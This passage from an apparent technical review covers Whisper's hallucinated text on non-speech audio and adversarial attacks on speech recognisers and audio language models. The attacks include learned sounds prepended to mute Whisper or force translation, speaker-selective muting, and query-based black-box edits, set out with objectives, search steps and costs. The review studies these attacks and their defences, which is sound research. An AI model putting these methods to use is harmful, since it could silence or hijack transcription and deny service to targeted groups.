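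Real background sound around a phrase can be worse than digital silence. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* adds two seconds of room tone, the faint noise of an empty room, before and after short spoken phrases. Large-v3 then transcribed 68.5% of them correctly instead of 69.8%. One Malay version fell from 41.1% to 35.4%. Its average character error rate more than doubled because a few per cent of its transcripts were more than twice as long as the phrase.

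### Why published rates differ so much

Published rates of invented text on recordings without speech range from 21% to 100% for Whisper large-v3 alone. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports one of these rates.

| Recordings without speech | What counts as an error | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
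| FSD50K sound effects, with Whisper's no-speech check | any text | 21.4% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
| More than 300,000 clips from several collections | any text | 40.3% | cited by Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
| ESC-50 environmental sounds, with the check | any text | 44.3% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
| 42 clips of room tone, without the check | words | 61.9% | *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* |
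| UrbanSound8K city sounds, with the check | any text | 76.1% | Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala |
| A non-speech test set | invented transcripts | 86.9% | Aparin and colleagues |
| 1,168 FSD50K clips, without the check | words | 89.9% | *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* |
| The same 1,168 clips | any text, even a full stop | 100% | *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* |

Some of the spread comes from how an error is defined. On room tone, large-v3 outputs words for 61.9% of clips, but it outputs some text for every clip, even if that is only a full stop.

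The software matters even more. Whisper estimates the probability that a recording contains no speech, and OpenAI's software discards the transcript if it is above a threshold, normally 60%. On FSD50K, Whisper produced some text for 21.4% of clips with this check and 100% without it, though the two studies used different selections of clips. The lower figure may also be wrong, because Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala also list exactly the same rate, 21.35%, for Whisper small.

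Rates for real speech are much lower. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) found invented phrases or sentences in roughly 1% of Whisper's transcripts in autumn 2023, more often when the speaker made long pauses. This doesn't conflict with the rates in the table, because with real speech the sound constrains most of the transcript.

The choice of recordings also has a large effect. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* searched several collections for clips on which large-v3 looped or wrote words where a voice detector found no speech. The search kept 54.7% of the clips from AudioSet, which consists of noisy YouTube recordings, and 0.41% of those from GigaSpeech, whose podcasts and YouTube videos are already cut to the parts with speech.

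Clips from such a search can't show how often a recogniser fails, because the researcher chose clips on which it failed. Large-v3 outputs words on 99.9% of the 4,421 speech-free clips in the resulting test set, but that figure mostly reflects how the researcher chose them. Turbo looped on only 17.2% of the clips chosen because large-v3 had looped on them. The 170 over-long transcripts of 2020 and the 102 loop-prone recordings have the same limitation. They are useful for testing a fix, but the 1,440 repetition clips allow a fairer comparison between models because they follow a fixed recipe.

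### Fixes and their costs

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared several ways to stop large-v3 from writing text for non-speech without retraining it. The table gives the average rate of such text over their three sets of non-speech recordings, and each method's effect on LibriSpeech's clearer test speech.

| Method | Text for non-speech | Word error rate on speech | Speech rejected as silence |
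|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper with its usual 60% check | 47.2% | 4.1% | 0.04% |
| Stricter 50% check | 46.0% | 4.2% | 0.08% |
| Separate voice detector (WhisperX) | 5.2% | 2.7% | 0% |
| Projection, only if silence seems possible | 4.1% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
| Projection on every recording | 0.9% | 13.0% | 10.5% |

The researchers developed projection themselves. They compared the decoder's internal vectors for non-speech clips that produced text with those for non-speech clips that did not, and found the four directions along which the two groups differed most. During transcription, the software removes the part of each vector that lies along those directions. This raises Whisper's estimated probability that a clip contains no speech, so the usual check discards more of the invented text. The milder version applies projection only if the original probability is at least 5%.

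The researchers favour the milder version because it needs no second model, but the voice detector looks like the better choice where one is available. The detector loses no speech, though it lets through about one percentage point more invented text. A list of commonly invented text helped much less, lowering the average rate only to 44.1%. Aparin and colleagues instead changed the encoder's internal values, which cut large-v3's rate from 86.9% to 27.3% with a small loss of accuracy on speech.

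A voice detector would do little against repeated speech, because it would keep the repeats as speech. Teaching the model to stop requires retraining. Mesolitica added recordings without speech to its training data, and its version of turbo then wrote words on only 9.3% of non-speech clips, compared with 80.7% for ordinary turbo. But this version also wrote nothing for 58.0% of the repetition clips and recovered only 41.1% of phrases that were actually spoken, compared with 68.0% for ordinary turbo. Some of this loss may come from its focus on Malay, since the phrases were in 83 languages.

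*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* tries to avoid this loss by training on both kinds of example. Its author collected phrases that Whisper tends to invent, generated synthetic speech of them, and trained large-v3 to transcribe these phrases but write nothing for noise or music. In each of 33 pairs of models, the only difference was that one model also trained on 22,845 spoken phrases. That model wrote words for fewer of the 4,421 speech-free clips in 31 pairs and recovered more spoken phrases in 32.

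The best model output words on one of the 42 clips of room tone, down from 26, and on 47.8% of the speech-free clips, down from 99.9%. It recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, up from 69.8%, but the training and test phrases came from the same synthesisers, so the gain on real voices may be smaller. It got worse on real speech, as its word error rate on LibriSpeech rose from 3.5% to 4.1% and its average character error rate over 58 languages rose from 30.5% to 39.8%.

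The paper treats a 4.0% error rate on LibriSpeech as the limit for a usable model, and its best model slightly exceeds it. Among the models within the limit that had been trained on the phrases, even the one that output words least often did so on 61.1% of the speech-free clips.

All 66 models were also trained on 2,514 clips of repeated speech with exact transcripts. Each then left out the speech in at most 0.6% of the repetition clips. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because one model had broken down during training and could not recover a single spoken phrase, yet still passed this test. The paper gives no ratio of written to spoken repeats for the retrained models, so we can't tell whether the training prevents runaway transcripts. The retrained models also started from large-v3, which already seldom wrote too many repeats. The author plans to retrain turbo, the OpenAI version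 with the worst loops, in the same way.

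## A short learned sound placed before the speech

An attacker can make a speech recogniser return an empty transcript by joining a certain short sound to the front of a recording. The sound immediately makes the end token the decoder's most likely choice. This is the opposite of a transcript that runs on because the end token never becomes the most likely choice. The hard part is finding the sound, which the attacker does using the model's gradients. The resulting universal segment works on nearly any recording, much as a printed patch can override the rest of a photograph for an image classifier.

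### Universal noise and the problem of timing

Earlier universal attacks added noise over the whole recording. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems* (Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues, 2019) computed about nine seconds of noise against Mozilla's DeepSpeech, a CTC recogniser. The method went through 5,000 recordings one at a time, found the smallest extra noise that would spoil each transcript, and added it to the noise accumulated so far. An attack succeeded if the number of character errors exceeded half the length of the original transcript. Noise 32 decibels quieter than the speech succeeded on 89.1% of new recordings, and random noise with the same maximum level was far less effective.

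The same noise spoiled 42.1% of transcripts from a WaveNet-based recogniser, which has a different design, and 63.3% when the noise was slightly louder. Neekhara and colleagues report a comparison with random noise only for DeepSpeech, so random noise may have spoiled some of these transcripts too.

In these tests the noise always started at the same instant as the recording. Attackers call this synchronisation, and it is hard to achieve outside a computer. If noise $d$ starts $\tau$ samples late, the model receives

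$$x[n]+d[n-\tau]\quad\text{instead of}\quad x[n]+d[n].$$

The delay leaves the start of the speech uncovered and changes how the two waves combine. For a tone of 1,000 Hz, a delay of half a millisecond, the time sound takes to travel 17 cm, is enough to turn reinforcement into cancellation. In *AudioFool*, Fakih, Kanj and colleagues (2023) calculate that a loudspeaker 10 metres away adds a delay of 233 samples at 8,000 samples a second. Someone who plays noise into a room also can't know when a person will start to speak. Universal noise should tolerate delays better than noise made for one recording, because its effect can't depend on overlapping a particular word, but Neekhara and colleagues report no test of this.

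In *AdvPulse*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained a half-second sound over random delays so that it would work at any point in the speech. When played through the air, it succeeded about 90% of the time indoors and 76% in vehicles. Fakih and colleagues instead built noise that repeats in a short cycle, so a delay hardly changes it. The noise changed one keyword classifier's output for about 95% of recordings, but another classifier's output for only 51 to 53%.

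Both studies attacked classifiers, which pick a single label, such as one of ten speakers or a few dozen command words. Half a second of sound can dominate a one-second command. Controlling the transcript of a whole sentence is harder, because the recogniser produces many more outputs.

### Before the speech instead of over it

*Exploring Targeted Universal Adversarial Perturbations to End-to-end ASR Models* (Lu, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared mixing a learned four-second sound into the speech with placing it before the speech. Placing it first avoids the timing problem because the sound always starts at sample 0 and never overlaps the words.

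Placing a learned sound before the speech leaves the speech the model receives almost unchanged. If the sound lasts 10,240 samples (0.64 s) and 400-sample frames start every 160 samples, the first 62 frames contain only the learned sound and are identical for every recording. The next two span the join. Because 10,240 is 64 times 160, every later frame matches a frame of the original recording, shifted 64 frames later.

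An attacker who can edit the file gets this alignment automatically. In a room, the attacker would have to play the sound just before someone speaks, so part of the timing problem returns.

Lu and colleagues tested three recognisers with the same encoder design and training data but different ways of producing text. They tried to make each recogniser return an empty transcript for every recording. As a control, they placed four seconds of silence before the speech. The table gives results for LibriSpeech's clearer test speech.

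| Recogniser | Word error rate, unedited | Word error rate after 4 s of silence | Empty transcripts, learned sound added to speech | Empty transcripts, learned sound placed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 4.9% | 11.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |
| Transducer | 2.6% | 4.5% | 14.7% | 41.2% |
| CTC | 3.6% | 3.6% | 3.3% | 1.3% |

Silence before the speech more than doubled the encoder-decoder's errors, but the model still got most words right, so a late start to the speech doesn't explain the empty transcripts. The researchers also plotted the model's attention for one recording with the sound added over the speech. The attention stayed on the opening, where the sound was, and the model ended the transcript without using the rest of the recording.

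For the transducer, the sound mixed into the speech worked mainly on recordings shorter than itself, while the sound placed before the speech worked about equally well at every length. Lu and colleagues suggest that the prepended sound puts the decoder's memory into a bad state that persists through the speech. The prepended sound had to be loud, with a peak only 3.5 decibels below that of the speech, compared with 31 decibels below for the encoder-decoder. When its peak was about 18 decibels below that of the speech, its success rate on the transducer fell to 3.3%.

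The CTC model resisted both versions, which the researchers attribute to its predicting each label independently. Since the three models share an encoder design, this is good evidence that the decoder matters. However, the CTC model resisted only attacks that aimed for a chosen output. When the aim was to cause any wrong transcript, universal added noise raised its word error rate to 106%, compared with 76% for the encoder-decoder and 87.5% for the transducer.

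The attack worked less often with longer target phrases. A prepended sound made the encoder-decoder write "thank you" for 99.9% of recordings and "to be or not to be" for 66.9%. Extending the second phrase with "that is the question" lowered the rate to 1.6%. The learned sounds resembled their target phrases, so it is unclear what a sound that makes the model write nothing would be like.

### Muting Whisper

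Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Muting Whisper*, looked for such a sound in a recogniser that many people use. They present silencing as a new goal, although Lu and colleagues had aimed for empty transcripts three years earlier. For $J$ training recordings $x^{(j)}$, they wanted the sound $a$ that maximises

$$\prod_{j=1}^{J}P\big(y_1=\text{end}\mid a\oplus x^{(j)}\big),\qquad |a[n]|\le 0.02.$$

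The symbol $\oplus$ means joining end to end, and $y_1$ is the first token of the transcript. The product is large only if the end token is likely for every recording, which makes the sound universal. The limit of 0.02, on a scale where the loudest possible sample is 1, keeps the sound 34 decibels below full volume.

The researchers trained the sound on 5.3 hours of LibriSpeech without changing Whisper's weights. They adjusted each of the sound's 10,240 samples in the direction the gradient indicated and cut back any that passed the limit. They trained a separate sound for each version of Whisper.

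The table shows the share of recordings for which Whisper produced no text. TED is a collection of talks, MGB is British television, and Artie is a set of recordings by volunteers. The last four columns are for translation into English.

| Version (parameters) | LibriSpeech | TED | MGB | Artie | French | German | Russian | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny (39 million) | 99.6% | 99.0% | 99.3% | 99.2% | 99.9% | 94.6% | 96.8% | 94.2% |
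| Base (74 million) | 99.5% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 97.4% | 73.1% | 70.0% | 34.1% | 7.9% |
| Small (244 million) | 98.7% | 99.5% | 93.5% | 97.0% | 53.4% | 59.1% | 39.2% | 65.7% |
| Medium (769 million) | 97.8% | 95.2% | 96.4% | 96.9% | 10.5% | 50.7% | 21.7% | 15.5% |

Results were similar for the English-only versions on English speech, and the lowest figure was 92.4%, for one version on Artie. The tests did not include Whisper's large versions. Shorter or quieter sounds worked less well, especially on the bigger models tested.

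Raina and colleagues describe the translation results as transfer to another task, but the language of the speech changed too. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two changes, so the medium version's sound might have worked much better on translation if the speakers had spoken the language it was trained on.

The few English failures were mostly long recordings. For the tiny version, their transcripts averaged 75 words without the attack, compared with 18 for the rest. At the test set's average pace, 75 words take about 26 seconds, so some of these recordings may have run past Whisper's 30-second limit into a second window, which would not contain the learned sound. This can't explain most of the medium version's failures, which averaged 43 words, or about 15 seconds.

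### Would any sound do?

As a control, Raina and colleagues placed a random sound before the speech, since a recogniser might write nothing after any strange noise. They report that Whisper behaved as if nothing had changed. They also confirmed that Whisper's own no-speech check never discarded a transcript, so the empty output came from the end token.

The tests across models are an even better control, because they show that the effect depends on matching the sound to the model. A sound trained to mute the tiny version is as short, quiet and unnatural as one trained for the medium version, but it muted none of the recordings on the base, small or medium versions, and the transcripts kept their usual length.

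*Muting Whisper* reports no test with silence. A large effect from silence is unlikely, given Lu and colleagues' silence control and the earlier finding that room tone around short phrases lowered Whisper large-v3's accuracy by only about one percentage point. Another useful control, which none of these papers reports, would be the learned sound played backwards. Over its full length, the reversed sound has the same magnitude spectrum as the original, so if it failed, the order of events within the sound would have to matter.

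The researchers base their claim that the sound is imperceptible on its length and level, not on a listening test. They also say it probably resembles static. A listener would quite likely hear a short hiss and still write down the right words, which is enough for the attack to count as adversarial.

According to the paper, the sound fails on other versions because the end token has no real sound, while a word such as "zoo" has one that every version has learned. To test this, the researchers compared the end token's vector in each version with the vectors for ordinary words. If these similarities varied between two versions no more than an ordinary word's similarities do, a muting sound that works on both should exist.

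The test predicts the results poorly. It rules out a single sound that works on both the English-only tiny and base versions, but training on three versions at once produced one that muted both more than 98% of the time. It allows a shared sound for the multilingual tiny and medium versions, but a sound trained on either had no effect on the other. Real sounds for words may be part of the explanation, but the comparison of vectors doesn't establish this.

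### Transcription turned into translation

Whisper can transcribe speech in its original language or translate it into English, depending on a prompt token. In *Controlling Whisper*, Raina and Gales (2024) overrode that token using only sound. They set the medium version to transcribe and trained a sound, placed before the speech, to make the model's own English translation the most likely output.

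The table shows the results for French speech. BLEU measures how closely a translation's wording matches a reference, with higher scores being better.

| Setting | Prepended sound | Maximum sample value | Probability that the output is English | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | none | – | 0.0% | 0.4 |
| Transcribe | 0.64 s | 0.02 | 42.9% | 8.6 |
| Transcribe | 0.64 s | 0.2 | 62.4% | 11.0 |
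| Transcribe | 5.12 s | 2.0 | 98.2% | 17.5 |
| Translate | none | – | 100% | 17.4 |

With the strongest sound, Whisper's output was about as good as its normal translation by this measure. That sound was eight times as long as the others and effectively had no loudness limit, since samples normally stay between −1 and 1. The quiet version, which had the same limits as the muting sound, worked less than half the time.

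The model's output for a single recording was hardly ever a mixture of French and English. A stronger sound switched more outputs to English, but the rest stayed in French. This suggests that the sound acts much like the task token, with the model doing one task or the other.

For German, Russian and Korean, the strong sound also produced English more than 95% of the time, but the translations were worse than normal. With Russian speech, 167 translations began with "however, it is clear that", while only one did without the attack. The model seems to have transcribed the learned sound as well as translating the speech.

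Raina and Gales compared the attack only with unedited speech, not with speech preceded by silence or random noise. The omission matters less here than it would for muting, because noise might make Whisper invent English text but would hardly produce a good translation of what a French speaker said. A control would still show how often five seconds of loud noise switches the task by accident.

### Audio language models

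*Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) extended both attacks to Qwen2-Audio, which joins Whisper large-v3's encoder to a language model, and to IBM's Granite-Speech. The attacks required longer sounds on these models. A 0.64 s sound muted none of Qwen2-Audio's outputs, though it raised the word error rate from 6.6% to 22.1%. A 1.6 s sound muted 95.5% of outputs, and a 3.2 s sound muted all of them.

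Granite-Speech was harder to mute. A 3.2 s sound muted 98.5% of its outputs with greedy decoding, but only 46.0% with beam search, which keeps several candidate outputs and compares their scores. The scoring favoured longer outputs, which made empty ones less likely. When the attack failed, the model sometimes repeated phrases or invented text.

The Qwen2-Audio results help answer the question that *Muting Whisper* left open. The researchers trained a sound on English speech with a request to transcribe it. The sound still muted 99.7% of outputs when they asked the model to translate the same English test speech into French, but only 74.0% when they asked it to transcribe German speech. For this model at least, changing the language of the speech can weaken the attack more than changing the task does.

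Another sound made Qwen2-Audio transcribe English speech when prompted to translate it into French. The model's word error rate was 6.3%, close to the 5.2% it achieved when prompted to transcribe.

Ma and colleagues also trained sounds to mute only some speakers. One aimed at women muted 92.2% of women's recordings and 14.7% of men's. The version aimed at men muted 71.2% of men's recordings and raised the error rate for women only from 4.5% to 6.6%. Another sound muted 92.6% of Mandarin recordings and no English ones. The researchers warn that such a sound could deny one group a service that appears to work normally for everyone else.

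The paper compares its attacks only with unedited recordings, but these selective sounds have a built-in control. If a sound stops the model from transcribing Mandarin but not English, it can't be working simply by drowning out the speech or pushing it later in the recording.

All of these prepending attacks need the target model's weights during training, and Ma and colleagues leave attacks without that access for future work. This requirement protects Whisper and Qwen2-Audio very little, because their weights are public. An attacker may not need the whole model. *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder* describes a universal targeted attack from 2025 that uses only the encoder, and different audio language models can share a public encoder. The same paper cites attacks in which computed background noise, played over the air, triggered malicious commands or made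 the answers much worse.

### Possible defences

None of the four papers on prepended sounds tested a defence. Raina and colleagues suggest transcribing each recording with several different models, though they note that this takes more computation. Their failed attempts to transfer sounds between models support the idea, but one of their sounds mutes two model versions at once, so the models would have to be chosen with care.

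Muting should be fairly easy to notice, because a separate voice detector would find speech in a recording whose transcript is empty. The detector might also remove the learned sound before transcription if it classified the sound as noise. Voice detection failed against reversed commands because they still resembled speech, but the muting sound resembles static. An attacker who knew about the detector could try to train a sound that the detector would classify as speech.

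A forced translation is harder to catch this way because the transcript is fluent and about the right length. Software could transcribe the recording again without its first few seconds and compare the two transcripts. They should differ only by the missing opening words if the recording is unedited. If it was attacked, the second transcript should be in the speaker's language instead of the translation.

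## Finding the phoneme or passage to change by querying the model

An attacker needs a model's weights to compute the prepended sounds. The weights of many commercial recognisers are secret, but customers can send in any recording to be transcribed, and the transcripts can help an attacker decide what to edit next. The hidden-command attack used a simple version of this method, trying a grid of settings and keeping the worst-sounding version that still worked. Four later attacks use the model's outputs more selectively.

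*Hear "No Evil", See "Kenansville"* (Abdullah, Rahman and colleagues, 2019) removes the faint frequencies from a word until its transcript changes. *PhantomSound* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2023) mixes snippets of other people's speech into a command. *SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues) alters a sentence's prosody (its rhythm, pitch and stress). The most recent attack, *MAIA* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), rewrites short passages of music.

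| Study | Feedback from the model | Queries | Measure of audible change | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdullah and colleagues | transcript | at most 15 per word | mean squared error, 61 listeners | at least 85%, any wrong transcript |
| Guo and colleagues | transcript | about 300 for any wrong transcript, 1,500 for a chosen one | size of the added sound, 20 listeners | 68%, chosen transcript |
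| Yu and colleagues | transcript | 1,157 on average | automatic naturalness score, 168 listeners | 84.9%, chosen transcript |
| Liu and colleagues | score for each answer | at most 1,000 | two automatic measures of distortion, 100 listeners | 78–80%, any wrong answer |

The attacks that need the fewest queries per success accept any wrong transcript, which is a much easier goal than a chosen one.

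### The smallest removal that works

Abdullah and colleagues designed their attack for a dissident whose phone calls a government transcribes automatically. The person at the other end should understand every word, but the software should get the words wrong. In one result, a recogniser turned "no evil" into "Kenansville", a town in Florida, which gave the paper its title.

The attack takes the Fourier transform of a stretch of speech, sets every tone below a threshold to zero and rebuilds the waveform. If $K$ is the set of removed tones in a stretch of $N$ samples, the mean squared error between the original $x$ and the edited version $x'$ is

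$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n}\left(x[n]-x'[n]\right)^2=\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{k\in K}|X(k)|^2 .$$

The error therefore equals the energy of the removed tones. Because energy depends on the square of a tone's strength, an attacker can remove many weak tones without removing much energy. If five tones have strengths of 10, 4, 2, 1 and 1, removing the weakest three takes out 60% of the tones but only about 5% of the energy (6 of 122 units).

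The researchers also tried singular spectrum analysis, which builds its components from the recording by comparing it with delayed copies of itself. Each component can contain several frequencies. The attack again drops the weakest components.

The attacker uses binary search to look for an amount to remove that is enough to change the transcript but not so much that the speech becomes unintelligible. In an example with invented numbers, a recogniser transcribes a word correctly until the attacker removes more than 61% of the word's components.

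| Query (invented example) | Components removed | Transcript | Range left to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | right | 50–100% |
| 2 | 75% | wrong | 50–75% |
| 3 | 62.5% | wrong | 50–62.5% |
| 4 | 56.3% | right | 56.3–62.5% |
| 5 | 59.4% | right | 59.4–62.5% |
| 6 | 60.9% | right | 60.9–62.5% |
| 7 | 61.7% | wrong | 60.9–61.7% |

After seven queries, the attacker has a version that works with 61.7% of the components removed, and knows it is within one percentage point of the limit. A half-second word at 16,000 samples a second has 4,001 distinct frequencies, so 12 queries are enough to find the exact number to remove, whereas removing one more component per query could take thousands.

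The search can miss a gentler edit if the transcript switches between right and wrong more than once as the edit gets stronger. If the recogniser in this example also failed between 20% and 25%, its transcript would still be correct at the first query, 50%, and the search would skip everything below that. The attack is therefore sure to find a boundary between right and wrong transcripts, but not always the one that damages the audio least.

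### Whole words and single sounds

Abdullah and colleagues tested the 1,000 most common English words on two Google recognisers, Facebook's Wit, DeepSpeech and Sphinx. All five got at least 85% of the words wrong before the mean squared error reached that of GSM, the compression used in older mobile phone networks. For comparison, they added white noise to 100 spoken words. Google mistranscribed only 35% of them, although the noise had lowered the sound quality to 1.06 on a scale from 1 to 5.

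Mean squared error is a poor guide to what a listener notices, though. Delaying a recording by half a millisecond makes no audible difference but can produce a large error, because the two waveforms no longer line up. A phone codec may change many details that people can't hear, so an edit with a smaller error than the codec's could still sound worse. The 0.0181 error of a modern mobile network is also less than three times the 0.0067 average for one set of edits, although the paper calls the difference an order of magnitude.

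A second experiment edited one phoneme at a time in 240 recorded sentences containing 7,600 phonemes. When the edits used the Fourier transform, the recognisers failed more often on edited vowels than on edited consonants, and a weaker edit was enough for most vowels. When they used singular spectrum analysis, all phonemes were about equally vulnerable.

The researchers suggest that recognisers learn the regular frequency pattern of vowels too closely, so disturbing that pattern causes errors. The difference between the two methods is consistent with this explanation, because singular spectrum analysis doesn't remove specific frequencies. But vowels tend to last longer than consonants, so an edit to a vowel alters more frames. Comparing vowels and consonants of equal length would help separate the two explanations.

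Editing one phoneme can also change how a model transcribes other words in the sentence. The researchers removed half of the components from a single phoneme and compared the new transcript with the old one using the cosine similarity of their word counts. For a sentence of ten different words, replacing three with new words gives a similarity of 0.7. The average similarity was 0.78 for Google's standard recogniser, 0.7 for DeepSpeech 2, 0.4 for the first DeepSpeech and 0.36 for Wit.

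The paper interprets Wit's average score of 0.36 as seven wrong words out of the next ten. That may be misleading, because Wit sometimes replaced an entire sentence with "nope" or "stop". The same average could come from a recogniser that gets about two thirds of sentences completely wrong and transcribes the rest as before.

The explanation given for these knock-on errors is that a recogniser uses the words it has already written to predict the next one. This can't explain errors that come before the edited word. After an edit to one sound in "temper", Google got even the first words of the sentence wrong, transcribing "the emperor had a mean temper" as "syempre Hanuman Temple". A recogniser that compares possible transcripts of the whole sentence could revise earlier words like this.

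The same edit works on speaker identification. The researchers trained Microsoft's service on 20 voices and estimated that an attacker would need to change about one phoneme in every eight words for a good chance of making the service name the wrong person.

### What listeners heard

To check that people could still follow the edited speech, Abdullah and colleagues had 61 paid online workers listen over the phone to a partly edited conversation of about a minute and write down what they heard. Their average accuracy was 98% for the unedited parts and 90% for the edited ones.

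The paper describes this difference as not statistically significant because its p-value of 0.024 is above the paper's chosen threshold of 0.01, though it is below the more common threshold of 0.05. Even a p-value above both thresholds would not show that the edit is harmless, and a drop of eight points is about what one would expect from an edit that slightly damages speech. Five of the 61 workers got the man's part of the conversation wrong, and these were the only errors on edited speech, so the damage may vary a lot between recordings.

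Most listeners understood the call, which is what the dissident needs. But they had the rest of the conversation to help them, while the recognisers in the word test received each word alone. Playing the 1,000 edited words to people one at a time would be a fairer comparison.

### Putting the frequencies back

The same edit could get banned speech past the software that checks videos on social media. *Compensating Removed Frequency Components* (Wang, Sun and Li, 2023) presents a defence that repairs a recording before it reaches the recogniser.

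Part of the repair relies on a side effect of the Fourier transform. Cutting a slice out of a tone spreads some of its energy over neighbouring frequencies, so the tones that survive the edit contain some information about the missing ones. The defence estimates each frequency of the original spectrum as a weighted sum of the edited spectrum $A$ around it:

$$\hat F(f)=\sum_{i=-L}^{L}\alpha_i\,A(f-i).$$

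The defence learns the weights $\alpha_i$ by linear regression on pairs of original and edited recordings. It then adds faint white noise, which puts a little energy into every frequency that is still empty. To choose its settings, it first counts the components weaker than 0.2% of the strongest one to estimate how much the attacker removed. If there are hardly any, it leaves the recording unchanged.

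Wang and colleagues tested this on DeepSpeech with 85% of the components removed, using two collections of English speech. The table gives word error rates.

| Speech | Length of each edited stretch | Unedited | Edited | Repaired with noise only | Repaired with both steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIMIT | one phoneme | 21.7% | 59.7% | 32.2% | 31.4% |
| TIMIT | one word | 21.7% | 79.4% | 57.0% | 56.8% |
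| VCTK | 80 ms | 48.7% | 89.7% | 64.1% | 57.1% |
| VCTK | 300 ms | 48.7% | 88.5% | 71.4% | 68.6% |

On phoneme-length edits, adding white noise removes between 62% and 72% of the added errors, even though the noise contains no information about the missing speech. The empty frequencies must therefore have caused most of those errors. One likely reason is that the recogniser takes a logarithm when it extracts features. Reducing a band from 1 to 0.001 changes its logarithm as much as reducing it from 1,000 to 1, but only the second change is likely to be audible in loud speech.

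Word-length edits are harder to repair, probably because they remove more of what the recogniser needs. Half or more of the errors they add remain after repair. A short, quiet consonant has its energy spread over many frequencies, so when the attacker transforms a whole word at once, each of the consonant's tones may fall below the threshold while the loud vowel remains. The errors that remained after repair were mostly in consonants.

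An attacker who knows about the defence can vary the removal strength so that the defence chooses the wrong settings. Wang and colleagues report that their system still removed 82.3% of the added errors when the strength changed every 80 ms. The attacker could also run the binary search against the repaired recordings and keep removing components until the recogniser failed. This would defeat the defence only if people could still understand the resulting audio.

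### Aiming for a chosen transcript

Binary search adjusts one number, but an attacker who wants a recogniser to output a particular wrong command has to adjust many, and knowing only that an attempt failed doesn't show which way to adjust them. Sometimes the recogniser returns nothing at all, as Google's did when Guo and colleagues mixed a recording of "stop" with one of "backward". Google's image classifier, given a mixture of a cat image and a dog image, still returned "cat" with 89% confidence.

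*PhantomSound* deals with this by changing the command in small steps. At each step, it adds a short clip of speech, queries the recogniser and keeps the clip if the new transcript is closer in spelling to the target. In the paper's illustration, "stop" becomes "stopwhat", then "stalk what", "back what" and finally "backward". The paper calls the clips phonemes, but they are 453 segments of 50 to 300 ms, cut at random from recordings of 200 speakers, so a clip may contain part of one sound or several sounds.

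The result is too loud at first, so a second stage makes it quieter. It tries $Q$ small random changes $\mu_q$ to the recording and notes for each whether the attack still works. The estimated gradient is

$$g=\sum_{q=1}^{Q}s_q\,\mu_q,$$

where $s_q$ is −1 if the attack still works and +1 if it fails. Moving against $g$ takes the recording away from the changes that break the attack. Each estimate costs 30 queries in the main experiment. An earlier method used each estimate for a single step and needed about 5,000 queries in total, while Guo and colleagues save queries by following the same estimate until the attack stops working. By this stage the added sound is closer to adversarial noise than to an audio edit, since the software is adjusting individual samples.

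The table gives the average number of queries for four commercial recognisers, and the success rates when a loudspeaker played the attacks to a phone 50 cm away, which recorded them for the recogniser.

| | Google | Microsoft | Amazon | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, any wrong transcript | 345 | 251 | 215 | 314 |
| Queries, chosen transcript | 1,997 | 1,232 | 1,229 | 1,548 |
| Chosen transcript, speech and added sound played together | 76% | 80% | 80% | 84% |
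| Chosen transcript, added sound played over a person's speech | 68% | 72% | 72% | 76% |
| Any wrong transcript, added sound played over a person's speech | 72% | 80% | 80% | 92% |

At the prices of the time, an attack on Google that produced any wrong transcript cost about $0.12 in queries and took under two minutes. An attack that produced a chosen transcript cost about $0.60 and took about ten minutes. Amazon's service took 26 seconds to return each transcript, so a chosen command took about nine hours.

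The success rates through the air are less impressive than they look, because the researchers played only five sounds, five times each, and all of them had already worked as files. The initial search for a sound that produced a chosen transcript succeeded 68% of the time, and it could not, for example, turn "call mom" into "call 911" on Google or IBM. The rates for "any wrong transcript" also count minor changes as successes, including "right" transcribed as "write", which sounds identical, and "yes" transcribed as "yeah", which would hardly change what a voice assistant does.

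Yu and colleagues also see only the transcript, but they get more information from each one by comparing both its spelling and its pronunciation with the target's. "Back" and "ok" are both two letter edits away from "book", but "back" sounds closer, so if the target is "back", an output of "book" counts as progress.

*SMACK* uses a generative speech model to make a new recording of the sentence from its text, rather than cutting or mixing the original. The new recording copies the speaker's general tone of voice, and a list of numbers $p$ controls how its prosody changes over time. The attacker searches for the best $p$ in two stages. The first is a genetic algorithm, which recombines and varies the best lists. It also inserts and deletes numbers, because a longer sentence may need a longer list.

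The second stage refines the best list by estimating a gradient. It adds $K$ sets of random noise $u_k$ to the list, scaled by $\sigma$, and weights each by the resulting score $L$:

$$g=\frac{1}{\sigma K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L(p+\sigma u_k)\,u_k .$$

Unlike $s_q$ in *PhantomSound*, $L$ can take many values, so it can show that one wrong transcript is closer to the target than another. It also includes a naturalness score from a separate program to discourage prosody that no person would use.

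The researchers chose 500 recordings and made five target phrases for each by replacing some or all of the words. The attack's success rate ranged from 79.7% on Sphinx to 90.6% on the Chinese service iFlytek, with an average of 1,157 queries. An existing attack that adds noise needed 9,620 queries for a subset of the same targets. Yu and colleagues credit the pronunciation score for the difference. Another likely cause is that there are far fewer prosody values than audio samples to search.

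The attack succeeded more often when the target phrase resembled the original in spelling or sound, which limits what an attacker can do with a given sentence. Among six harmful commands, "open the door" worked every time, while a longer command to transfer money worked 73.3% of the time. Against speaker recognition, where the attack also used the system's confidence score, it succeeded 99.2% of the time with an average of 848 queries.

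### Loudspeakers and listeners

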